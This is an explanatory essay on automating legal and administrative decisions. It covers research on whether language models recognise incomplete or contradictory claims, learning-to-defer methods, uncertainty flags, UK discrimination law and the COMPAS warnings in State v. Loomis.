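Court-made law develops when people bring cases that an old rule fits badly and judges refine or abandon the rule. Rebecca Crootof argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019) that combining human judges with AI could slow this process. Writing a rule into software gives it a new kind of permanence, which strengthens the common law's tendency to stick with precedent. The law may then stagnate, and courts may lose legitimacy as their rules diverge from what people accept.

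Crootof starts from a report that Estonia planned to have software decide contract claims of up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was building an AI judge. Under such a plan, the software would rule against a small trader who had a good argument that an old rule was unfair, and the trader would then have to decide whether an appeal was worth the cost. If few people appealed, judges would hear few of the arguments that might change the rule.

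The danger seems smaller where legislatures make most of the law. When a parliament changes a tax allowance, a programmer can apply the change to every return at once, which is quicker than retraining thousands of officials. Human habits can also be hard to change. The Houston magistrates, for example, followed personal formulas that couldn't be amended because nobody had written them down.

*The Fiscal Code of Germany* also allows a tax office to make an assessment provisional while the Federal Fiscal Court considers how to interpret the relevant law. Fully automated notices can be provisional too, if the finance ministry has ordered this for all cases of that type. A ruling in one taxpayer's case can then change the bills of many others. Somebody still has to bring the first case, so this answers only part of Crootof's worry.

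### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Dividing cases also changes the reviewers' work. A caseworker who receives only suspicious claims may come to think that most claimants cheat. Another may see so many serious irregularities that smaller ones start to look normal. Both have lost their sense of what an ordinary file looks like, and new staff may never acquire it. Wu's comparison with flying also applies here. In 2013, US aviation regulators urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because constant autopilot use could erode their skills.

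The usual answer is to mix ordinary cases into the reviewers' work, which random selection already does. But the German audit suggests that reviewers can carry habits from flagged cases over to ordinary ones. Officials who spent most of their time answering the filter's notes treated the randomly selected returns the same way, although the audit cannot show that habit was the reason, since lack of time would also explain it. Mixing may work better if reviewers cannot tell which files the software has flagged and have to judge each one themselves.

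### Two grades of process

A machine quickly decides the cases that count as easy, and a person decides the rest. In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that in all but the most trivial or routine cases, people should be able to explain their case, receive a judgment and an explanation from a human, and appeal. This is partly because he thinks whoever decides should understand from experience what it means to lose an income or go to prison.

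Pasquale especially worries that agencies will buy these rights from people who need money. He imagines a disability scheme that offers an extra $20 a month to claimants who let a program monitor their social media, decide whether they are fit to work, and end their benefits without appeal. Poor claimants have more reason to accept than rich ones, so mainly the poor would end up with the weaker process.

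The German Code already allows fewer procedural protections for automated notices. Normally the tax office should hear from a taxpayer before departing from what she declared, to her disadvantage, and should give reasons where she needs them to understand the decision. When it issues decisions by automated means, it may skip the hearing, and it may also omit the reasons if the individual case does not call for them. This hardly matters to the technician whose return was accepted as filed, because she got what she asked for, and got it faster, but it would matter if the software had disallowed a deduction without giving a reason.

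### Granting without refusing

This suggests dividing the work differently, so that software may grant an application but only a person may refuse it. Canada follows this rule for eligibility. Under the German rules, by contrast, an automated notice can go against the taxpayer. Finland's law also lets software decide either way, but it relaxes the required remedy for people who get what they want. Under a grant-only rule, Michigan's MiDAS system could have closed a case for lack of evidence, but a person would have had to make every finding of fraud, and that person would also have needed better rules than the ones Michigan's staff used.

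The main argument for letting software grant applications but not refuse them is that wrong refusals and wrong grants harm different people. A wrong refusal can deprive one applicant of their income or a visit to a dying parent, while the harm from a wrong grant is usually spread across the public. Suppose software grants 6,000 of 10,000 applications and leaves 4,000 to staff. Letting it also refuse the 500 weakest of those would reduce the staff's work by an eighth. But if one in ten of those refusals were wrong, 50 people would be wrongly refused without anyone having considered their case.

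Grant-only rules need random checks even more than symmetrical ones do, because complaints rarely reveal wrong grants. Grant-only rules can also disadvantage applicants, even though the software never refuses anyone. Applicants outside the fast track may wait longer, and an officer may read a file with more suspicion knowing that the software did not clear it. If past officers were too strict with applicants from one country, software trained on their approvals will send fewer of those applicants down the fast track.

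Some decisions have no clearly generous outcome. If software grants a tenant's claim to get a deposit back, it also refuses the landlord's claim to keep it. Releasing a defendant helps him but may endanger someone else. The rule fits best where a person asks the state for something and no particular opponent loses if they get it.

This approach works less well when there is not enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes software for distributing humanitarian aid that may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". So far the software has been trained only on a simulated population. If the budget is fixed and reviewers only work down the queue from the top until the money runs out, they would never look at the people ranked last. Those households would go without help even though the software had rejected nobody.

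## Colorado's test of whether AI knows when it cannot yet decide

Software that decides some of an agency's cases must leave alone the ones it cannot yet decide. Michigan's system could not do this, because its rules treated silence as proof of fraud. A language model has no such built-in rule and can read a claimant's story in ordinary words, so it might notice when a decisive fact is missing. Afane and colleagues at Stanford tested this with Colorado's labour department. The department gave them the materials it uses to teach adjudicators, the officials who decide claims, when they know enough to decide.

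The researchers wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits. They withheld between one and four decisive facts from 56 percent of the questions, so the right answer to those was "inconclusive". They put the questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. All four received the same Colorado statutes, regulations and official guidance with each question.

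The products answered 84 to 90 percent of the complete cases correctly, but on average they recognised only 15 percent of the incomplete ones as incomplete. They did much better when more facts were missing. GPT 5.2 recognised 70 percent of the cases that lacked four facts, while Sonnet 4.5 and NotebookLM recognised 7 percent of those that lacked one. An adjudicator would most need a warning when only one fact is missing, because the claim looks almost complete.

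Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 94 of 139 incomplete cases (68 percent), although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Wrongly approving an incomplete claim can hurt the claimant too, since the agency may later demand the money back.

The standard prompt probably explains part of the failure, because it asked for a "clear determination" and did not mention the option of withholding one. But a busy official might well ask the same way, and an official who already knew a fact was missing would not need software to point it out.

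### Firmer instructions and what they cost

The researchers then told three of the models to answer "inconclusive" when critical information was missing, to name the missing facts, and to check every statutory requirement. They also told the models to assume that claimants were available for work and had earned enough to qualify, unless the question indicated otherwise. Without that assumption, a model could have called nearly every case incomplete because the question left out these routine facts.

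| Product | Complete cases, standard prompt | Incomplete cases, standard prompt | Complete cases, firmer instructions | Incomplete cases, firmer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

The trade-off was clearest in GPT 5.2. The share of incomplete cases it recognised rose from 30 to 90 percent, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 percent. A needless "inconclusive" is a less serious mistake than a wrong refusal, but it sends an adjudicator to collect facts that are already on file while the claimant waits for money. Gemini 3, by contrast, gained 50 percentage points on incomplete cases and lost only two on complete ones. Sonnet 4.5 improved on both, though it still missed more than half of the incomplete cases.

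Asking for more elaborate reasoning did not solve the problem. The researchers kept the firmer instructions and added five established techniques to GPT 5.2, such as writing out intermediate steps or having several copies of the model debate the answer. These versions recognized 49 to 64 percent of incomplete cases, compared with 90 percent with the instructions alone. When the researchers also told these versions to search for gaps, they recognized 84 to 96 percent, but their accuracy on complete cases dropped to between 50 and 74 percent.

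### A checklist before the decision

Afane and colleagues therefore split the task into stages. Their method, SPEC (Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists), makes a series of separate calls to a language model, and each stage receives the results of earlier ones. The claim of the Colorado worker who quit after a pay cut shows how the stages work together.

The first stage finds the guidance on pay cuts and copies the relevant passages in full, without drawing any conclusions. A second call turns them into a checklist. For this claim, it contains the two requirements (the cut was unreasonable, and the worker objected and did not accept it), the points an adjudicator should weigh, and any principles from past cases.

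A third call compares the checklist with the claim, and may mark an item as satisfied only if it can quote the words that satisfy it. It can quote the old and new wages and the going local rate, which bear on whether the cut was unreasonable. It finds no mention of an objection, so it marks that item as unaddressed, and as critical because the rules require it.

The next call, the supervisor, reviews both the checklist and the comparison. It can reject a match that is legally too weak and dismiss a gap if the missing fact follows from the stated ones or could not change the outcome. Here it might accept that a worker who quit within a week had not agreed to the new wage. But quitting does not show that the worker objected first, so that gap should remain. If any critical gap remains, the system answers "inconclusive" and lists what to find out. Otherwise it decides the claim.

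SPEC accepts a statement as true unless another statement contradicts it. In the pay-cut claim, it would accept the employer's statement that the budget forced the cut. Without this rule, every statement would need proof, but the rule also prevents SPEC from catching a lie that nobody has disputed. If the worker and the employer disagree about a decisive point, SPEC treats the conflict as a gap for an adjudicator to resolve.

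SPEC, running on Sonnet 4.5, scored 89 percent on both complete and incomplete cases. With the standard prompt, the same model had recognised only 8 percent of the incomplete cases. When the researchers removed the separate supervisor and combined the comparison and review in one call, recognition of incomplete cases fell to 70 percent and accuracy on complete ones to 85 percent. They conclude that the supervisor contributes most to finding gaps. The evidence for that is thin, because a version that did all three steps in one call recognised 75 percent, and the five-point difference amounts to about seven cases. The results support separating the steps more strongly than they support ranking the steps by importance.

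The trade-off did not disappear entirely either. With Gemini 3, SPEC decided too readily, and with GPT 5.2 it was more hesitant about complete cases.

### What 89 percent would mean in a benefits office

The researchers made their incomplete cases by deleting facts from complete ones, but in real claims people give vague answers, contradict each other and disagree about which facts matter. The study covers only one state's rules, and no adjudicators used SPEC during it.

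Real claims may also be incomplete far more often than the test cases were. In a related Colorado trial, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) found that adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of claims from people who had quit (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). Suppose 870 of 1,000 claims are incomplete and SPEC performs as well as it did in the test. It would correctly decide about 116 of the 130 complete claims, but also decide about 96 of the incomplete ones. It would then have made more than 40 percent of its decisions without a necessary fact.

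Afane and colleagues cite the same 87 percent to argue that SPEC's advantage over ordinary prompting would be even larger in practice. They are probably right, because Sonnet 4.5 with the standard prompt would decide about 800 of the 870 incomplete claims. But the calculation is also a strong reason not to let SPEC decide claims unsupervised. It looks more useful for identifying what an adjudicator should ask.

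The trial gives some reason for caution about whether such a list would help adjudicators work better. Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators draft follow-up questions for 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with and without an AI tool. The tool, which was not SPEC, suggested topics and drafted questions. Quality reviewers compared the questionnaires without knowing which ones the tool had helped to write. Although all eight adjudicators called it useful, the reviewers saw no clear overall improvement, and the tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance.

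Two of them said that the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and the reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires those two wrote with its help. The tool may help weaker adjudicators catch up. It used a small model that could run inside the state's secure systems, and the participants had no backlog to clear, so results might differ with a stronger model or in a busier office. Stanford RegLab, the lab behind both studies, stresses that people still make the judgment. Its *Arnold Ventures Features RegLab's Work in Colorado* (2026) describes the pilot as support for adjudicators' fact-finding.

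### When the facts contradict each other

A claim can also contain facts that conflict. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) tested six models on short US income tax cases. In one, Alice earned $39,212 and filed her tax return separately from her husband, Bob, so she owed $6,621. The researchers added a sentence saying that the couple filed jointly, but kept the original statement. The models could return a dollar amount, or a blank if the facts did not settle the answer. GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 again.

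This was typical of the four models that did best on the unaltered cases. They left the answer blank in at most 15 percent of the 108 contradictory cases, and in 63 to 76 percent they gave the answer to the original version. Software that read only the number in their output would have had no sign of a problem.

As in Colorado, a separate check caught contradictions that the models missed while working out the answer. When asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, without calculating any tax, the same four models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictory cases. Sadowski and Chudziak then added this check as one extra call and withheld the answer whenever it reported a contradiction. With the check, all six models withheld an answer in 70 to 83 percent of the contradictory cases, and their accuracy on the unaltered cases fell by about five points at most.

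The check was much less reliable about missing facts. It reported missing facts in 80 percent of the unaltered cases, often because a strict reader could have asked for details such as age or itemised deductions. An agency that acted on all those warnings would send most ordinary returns to a person. The researchers avoided this by acting only on reports of a contradiction.

The models did better with missing facts when they were solving the cases. When a necessary figure such as Alice's income was removed, they left the answer blank in 27 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the model, and almost never gave the original answer. These results seem to conflict with Colorado's, possibly because the tax prompt explicitly offered a blank as an answer. The type of missing fact may also matter, since a tax calculation cannot proceed without an income, but a model can write a fluent paragraph about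 a pay cut without knowing whether the worker objected.

### When the right precedent is missing

Sometimes the missing element is the law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used passages in which an American court cites an earlier case and summarises what it decided (its holding). The test hides the summary and offers five candidates. Demir added a "none of these" option and, in 1,670 of 5,314 passages, replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

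Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of the altered passages. Jev, the most cautious system, returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of the altered passages, but it also chose "none of these" in 26 percent of the passages where the right holding was available. No text-generating model made that second mistake in more than 8 percent. Demir tested mostly inexpensive models at low reasoning settings, so the strongest models might do better.

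Comparing two models' answers reduced the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of held-out passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a second model agreed, the figure fell to 9.4 percent, but the share of passages sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. A lawyer may accept this tradeoff because looking up a case takes minutes, while a wrong citation in a court filing can lead to sanctions.

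Some older models have done better when more of the law was missing. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) removed the evidence needed to answer questions about statutes. GPT-4o detected that it was missing 72 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the weaker HyperClovaX-14B. An absent statute may be easier to detect than a plausible substitute.

### Results with newer models

The trade-off found in Colorado also appears in more recent models. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built pairs of client consultations from 432 Chinese civil judgments. One version in each pair contained the decisive facts, and the other omitted some of them. The researchers told the models to predict the verdict if the facts were clear and otherwise to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 80 to 84 percent of the incomplete consultations as incomplete, but only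 about 61 percent of the complete ones as complete, so in many cases they asked for more information when they already had enough.

Without such instructions, the older GPT-5.4 and two Chinese models explicitly said in only 4 to 7 percent of incomplete consultations that facts were lacking. That figure somewhat understates their performance, because in another 27 to 35 percent they explained how the answer would depend on the missing details. But in 34 to 41 percent they simply predicted the verdict.

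More training in reasoning may not fix this. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research by Kirichenko and colleagues in which such training worsened abstention by an average of 24 percent. Another option is to train directly for abstention. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues trained models to score legal answers and prefer "the context is insufficient" when the supporting passage is absent. Their best version ranked pairs of answers correctly up to 25.6 percentage points more often than before. Developers could use such scores to train a legal assistant, but the study tested only the scoring.

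A model that notices facts are missing must also ask about the right ones. In *DLawBench* (2026), a test of longer legal consultations, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.730 for including the relevant facts in its final memo but only 0.355 for asking the follow-up questions the case needed. Zhang and colleagues found that asking the wrong questions can lead to worse verdict predictions than asking none. They scored predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement with the court. On incomplete consultations, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 without asking anything, 0.557 after questions that recovered the missing facts, and 0.386 after questions that missed them.

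## Credit and reoffending predictions: sending only the uncertain ones to a person

The language models in the Colorado test answered in words and rarely detected missing facts. A statistical model that predicts whether a borrower will default or an offender will commit another crime instead produces a probability, so a lender or court can identify uncertain cases by how close the probability is to 50%. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways of treating these cases and whether either would be lawful in the United Kingdom.

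Under both abstention and "selective friction", a loan officer or judge makes every decision and the software only advises. With abstention, the system withholds uncertain predictions, so the person decides those cases without one. With selective friction, the person sees every prediction, and a yellow flag marks the uncertain ones. A lender could go further and let the software decide the clear applications alone, referring only the uncertain ones to a loan officer. All three designs need a way to decide which predictions are too uncertain.

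### From a probability to a flag

Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy, in bits. If *p* is the predicted probability that an applicant will repay, then

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when *p* is 0.5 and both outcomes are equally likely. It falls to 0.88 bits at 0.7 and 0.47 bits at 0.9, and reaches zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Entropy is symmetrical, so a 30 percent chance of repayment scores the same as a 70 percent chance. The organisation chooses a threshold and treats every prediction with entropy at or above it as uncertain. A threshold of 0.8 bits covers probabilities between about 24 and 76 percent, so it would select the applicant at 70 percent but not the one at 90 percent.

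With only two possible outcomes, an entropy threshold selects the same cases as a band centred on 50 percent, which is the wrong place for many lenders. Sargeant and colleagues assume that the software predicts whichever outcome is more likely, which puts the dividing line at 50 percent. Suppose a lender instead refuses anyone whose risk of default exceeds 20 percent. An applicant at 21 percent only just fails, but the entropy is 0.74 bits, so the system doesn't flag the case. It does flag an applicant at 50 percent, even though the lender's policy plainly rules out the loan. Such a lender would do better to choose cases for review by how close the applicant's risk is to its own cut-off.

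The threshold is also of little use if the probabilities are wrong. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the people it gives a 70 percent chance of repaying do repay. Sargeant and colleagues assume this holds across the whole population but not within each demographic group, and they note that organisations rarely check either. Even when a model is well calibrated, entropy does not show why a prediction is uncertain, and it can be low when a decisive fact is missing, as in the Colorado claims.

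### Whether a person would do better

When a model is highly uncertain, it may well be wrong, but that isn't evidence that a person would be right. Suppose a system refers 200 of 1,000 cases to a reviewer, and the model would have got 70 of those 200 wrong. A reviewer who errs 30 percent of the time makes 60 mistakes, so 200 reviews prevent ten mistakes. A reviewer who errs 45 percent of the time makes 90, which is 20 more than the model. Both reviewers might do well on ordinary cases, but referral reduces mistakes only if their error rate on the referred cases is below the model's 35 percent.

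In credit and criminal justice, there is some reason to doubt that sending uncertain cases to a person helps. A doctor who is unsure about a scan can often order another test, but a loan officer has to forecast a future event. Sargeant and colleagues point out that the officer has no better access to the future than the model, and so needs information the model lacks to do better. Lenders also find it hard to measure how well their officers do, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

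Tests of selective automation can report good results without measuring how well reviewers decide. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested software from the company JudicialMind on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The software predicted from the facts whether the court had found a violation. When it decided a case itself, it was right 96.8 percent of the time, and it sent 96.3 percent of the cases it would have got wrong to a person. Saka counts those errors as caught, regardless of what a reviewer would have decided. The errors that escaped review came to 0.5 percent of all cases, which implies that the software decided only about one case in six. The court had found a violation in 89.8 percent of the cases, so a program that always predicted one would have been right that often.

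The amount of human review a system needs depends on how well its confidence predicts its mistakes, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5 percent. Reaching 76 percent required people to review 39.2 percent of the cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6 percent with Sonnet 5.

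### Teaching the system about its reviewer

A method called learning to defer builds the comparison with the reviewer into the software. C.K. Chow had studied machines that decline to answer in the 1950s, but that work considered only the machine's own uncertainty. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed that a system should also learn where the human expert is strong or biased. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the ideal rule, which is to refer a case *x* if

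P(the reviewer is right, given *x*) ≥ P(the model's best answer is right, given *x*)

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 65 percent chance of repaying, and the loan officer is right about such applicants 60 percent of the time. The system should decide this case itself, although an entropy threshold would have referred it to the officer. Another applicant is a fruit picker who earns their income in three months of the year. The model predicts an 80 percent chance of default, but the officer knows the local farms and is right about seasonal workers 90 percent of the time. That case should go to the officer, even though the model's confidence is fairly high.

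In training, the system counts one error for each case decided wrongly, whether by the model or the reviewer. This count is hard to minimise directly because a small adjustment to the model usually doesn't change it. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag replaced the count with a smooth measure. Minimising this measure leads to the same rule as minimising the count would.

The training data are hard to get. The system needs past cases with a known outcome and the reviewer's own answer to each. With several reviewers, standard methods need every reviewer's answer on every case. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40 percent of those answers. Even so, a lender would have to ask busy officers to decide old applications again without telling them what happened. It could use only applications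 it had approved, since rejected ones have no outcome.

Recent work drops some of the field's simpler assumptions, such as that a reviewer is equally good all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and refers fewer cases when accuracy drops. It outperformed standard learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. A lender could hardly use it in this form, because it may take years to find out whether a loan decision was right.

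Other researchers let the system choose what the reviewer sees. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that selects both an expert and a source of extra information for that expert, weighing the expected gain in accuracy against the cost of each. A lender might then pay for a bank statement only when the officer who will read it is likely to decide better with it. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), a human makes every decision and the system learns only which information to disclose. This is close to abstention as Sargeant and colleagues define it, except that the system would withhold predictions it estimates will mislead the human, which can include predictions the model is confident in.

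Referral can also change how accurate the reviewer is. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that standard methods refer too many cases of the rarer type. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up about 3 percent of the training images. When three methods had to refer roughly 10 percent of all scans, they referred 38 to 48 percent of the scans in that class.

Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images that such a system had referred. Some participants got an even mix of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, and others got mostly one type. Those who got mostly one type did worse on whichever type was more common. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after a long run of the same one, as students do in multiple-choice exams. The participants were not astronomers, and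 that explanation came from an exploratory analysis. Still, most borrowers repay, so the files referred to a loan officer may contain a far higher share of future defaulters than ordinary files do, and an error rate measured on ordinary files may not apply to them.

### Unequal referral

Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier example are loan applications from two groups. The system refers 120 of the 800 applications from the larger group (15 percent) and 80 of the 200 from the smaller one (40 percent). Applications from the smaller group are more than twice as likely to be referred, even though the system applies the same threshold to everyone.

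Sargeant and colleagues expect this pattern where past discrimination or sparse records have left a group with incomplete credit histories. Referred applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer reviews their file. In some cases the uncertainty is an error that the developer could correct, because the model's probabilities are badly calibrated for that group.

Whether unequal referral harms the smaller group also depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose the model would be wrong on 35 percent of the referred cases in each group. If the reviewer is wrong on 45 percent, referral adds 12 mistakes in the larger group (1.5 per 100 applicants) and 8 in the smaller one (4 per 100). If the reviewer is wrong on 30 percent, referral prevents 0.75 mistakes per 100 applicants in the larger group and 2 per 100 in the smaller. The reviewer's accuracy therefore has a larger effect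 on the error rate of the group that the system refers more often.

### Groups about which the model is wrongly confident

A group can also suffer because the system refers too few of its members. In selective classification, a model predicts only when its confidence passes a threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested such models on five datasets of photographs, online comments, chest X-rays and pairs of sentences. On all five, as the models abstained more often, their average accuracy rose on the cases they still predicted. Accuracy rose less for the groups that had started with the lowest accuracy, and for some it fell.

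In the sentence task, the model judged whether one sentence follows from another. When it answered every question, it was right 65 percent of the time for the worst-served group and 77 percent for the next worst. When it abstained on half of all questions, those figures rose to 75 and 95 percent, and the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20. In a task about hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more.

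Accuracy can fall in this way when a model is more confident in its mistakes than in its correct answers. For example, a model might be right about 60 people in a group of 100 and wrong about 40, but confident in 30 of the right predictions and 35 of the wrong ones. If it abstains on everyone else, only 30 of the remaining 65 predictions are right, so accuracy drops from 60 to 46 percent.

Such errors often come from a shortcut. In the X-ray data, the model had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube, and it learned to detect the tube instead. It did badly on patients who had fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed. A credit model might similarly learn that a short credit history means a bad risk. It would then be confidently wrong about a reliable borrower who has just moved to the country, and the case would not be flagged and sent to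 a person.

Jones and colleagues chose datasets already known to contain shortcuts, and none concerned credit or reoffending. Their results show that abstention can widen gaps between groups, but not how often it does so in lending or sentencing. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstention improved accuracy for all groups. That training requires data on each person's group, which a lender may not have.

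### What the reviewer does with a flagged prediction

If the software flags its uncertain predictions instead of hiding them, there are four possible results, because a prediction can be low-risk or high-risk, and either kind can be flagged or unflagged. Sargeant and colleagues simplify the two settings so that a low-risk prediction points to a loan or a light sentence, and a high-risk one to a loan refusal or a strict sentence.

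| Uncertain prediction | Reviewer agrees | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Loan or light sentence | Refusal or strict sentence |
| High risk | Refusal or strict sentence | Loan or light sentence |

A reviewer who agrees with the model may have checked the file and found the prediction sound, or may have ignored the flag. If the reviewer ignored it and someone from a group that the data covers poorly is refused a loan, the model's weakness affects the decision uncorrected.

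Sargeant and colleagues worry most about overrides of low-risk predictions. In these cases, the applicant would have got the loan if the reviewer had followed the software, but the flag gave the reviewer a reason to doubt the prediction. The reviewer may know something relevant or may be acting on prejudice. Overrides of high-risk predictions could most help people with little credit history, because a loan officer can add information missing from their records. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They cite research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang as evidence about lenders, but that study is about bail judges, so it doesn't show how loan officers behave.

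Whether flags help a group depends on which of the two kinds of override is more common. Suppose 80 applicants from the smaller group get flags, 50 with low-risk predictions and 30 with high-risk ones. If officers override 20 of the low-risk predictions and 5 of the high-risk ones, the number of loans falls from 50 to 35. If they still make 25 overrides, but 5 are of low-risk predictions and 20 are of high-risk ones, the number rises to 65.

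### Flags and abstention under the Equality Act

Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics in services such as lending and in public functions such as policing. It exempts judicial functions, so the analysis by Sargeant and colleagues applies better to a police force that scores offenders than to a judge who sentences them. West Yorkshire Police, for example, uses a commercial system that grades people's likelihood of reoffending as low, medium or high.

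Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and the law allows almost no excuse for it. Sargeant and colleagues think an entropy threshold probably does not count as direct discrimination. British courts have generally wanted a very close match between the criterion and the characteristic, as between pregnancy and being female. Entropy depends on many things besides group membership, including data quality and how well the model fits the data.

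Indirect discrimination is the greater legal risk. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. In the example, a rejected applicant from the smaller group would argue that the abstention threshold is such a rule, citing the referral rates of 40 and 15 percent and the slower, less consistent process that referred applicants face. The lender would reply that it aims to avoid wrong refusals, but it would have to show that sending uncertain cases to unaided officers reduces errors and that no less discriminatory method would work.

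Sargeant and colleagues argue that flags are easier to defend at each of these steps. Everyone goes through the same process, the officer still has the prediction, and it is harder to argue that abstention is necessary when flags are an alternative. They add that a lender using flags would still lose if evidence from its own operation showed that the flags led to biased overrides.

The argument is persuasive about delay and inconsistency but weaker on two other points. Abstention is a disadvantage only if a decision made without the software is worse, and in criminal justice Sargeant and colleagues themselves treat the unaided human decision as the normal one. A person whose supervising officer never sees an unreliable score may be better off. The value of the withheld prediction also varies. A 50 percent forecast gives the officer no new information if half of all offenders reoffend, but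 if only 5 percent of borrowers default, the same forecast marks an applicant as ten times riskier than average, and withholding it deprives the lender of important information.

One suggested alternative is for a lender to set different thresholds for different groups so that it refers applicants from each group to a person at the same rate. The lender would then be treating applicants differently because of race or sex, and anyone who fared worse as a result might claim direct discrimination, to which proportionality is no defence. Recalibrating the model carries less of this risk if the developer can do it without using group membership in individual decisions.

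Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before they adopt a system. In a 2020 facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, without requiring proof that it was. By the same reasoning, a police force that buys a reoffending tool should ask the supplier how uncertain its predictions are for each group. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate, so a disparity may stay hidden until a customer sues.

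### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

Whether flags work depends on how people respond to warnings, and American courts have used warnings with risk scores for years. The leading case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to lesser charges of fleeing an officer and using a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from one to ten, and he scored high on all three of its risk scales.

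That report already contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless argued that they were a factor in choosing the sentence, and the trial judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores violated due process, partly because the company kept its method secret and he could not test its accuracy. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of COMPAS. Judges may consider a score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely live in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. And every sentencing report with a COMPAS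 score must carry five cautions:

- The company treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside it knows how the tool weighs each factor.
- The scores rest on group data and identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
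- Its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given them little or no weight. But people can't reliably report whether a score influenced them, because a number seen before a decision can pull the decision towards it without their noticing. Sargeant and colleagues cite this anchoring effect as a reason to doubt that the cautions would make judges more sceptical. They also see the ruling as following the same logic as flags, since the judge keeps the prediction and reads about its limits. However, a flag marks only some predictions, while the five Wisconsin cautions are the same on every report, so a judge can't learn from them whether one defendant's score is more doubtful than another's.

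*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the cautions by showing 878 Americans with jury experience fifty past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended. The cautions changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions about bail. Participants became no better at picking out the defendants who reoffended within two years. Simpler wording made essentially no difference, nor did telling participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were.

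Engel and Grgić-Hlača changed participants' decisions only when they combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. Participants then followed the software less often, but they departed from it more when its advice was closer to the truth. The experiment used lay people and general warnings, so trained officers might respond better to a flag that appears on one prediction in five. But flags still risk both failures seen in the experiment, where people ignored mild warnings and strong ones led them to reject good advice.

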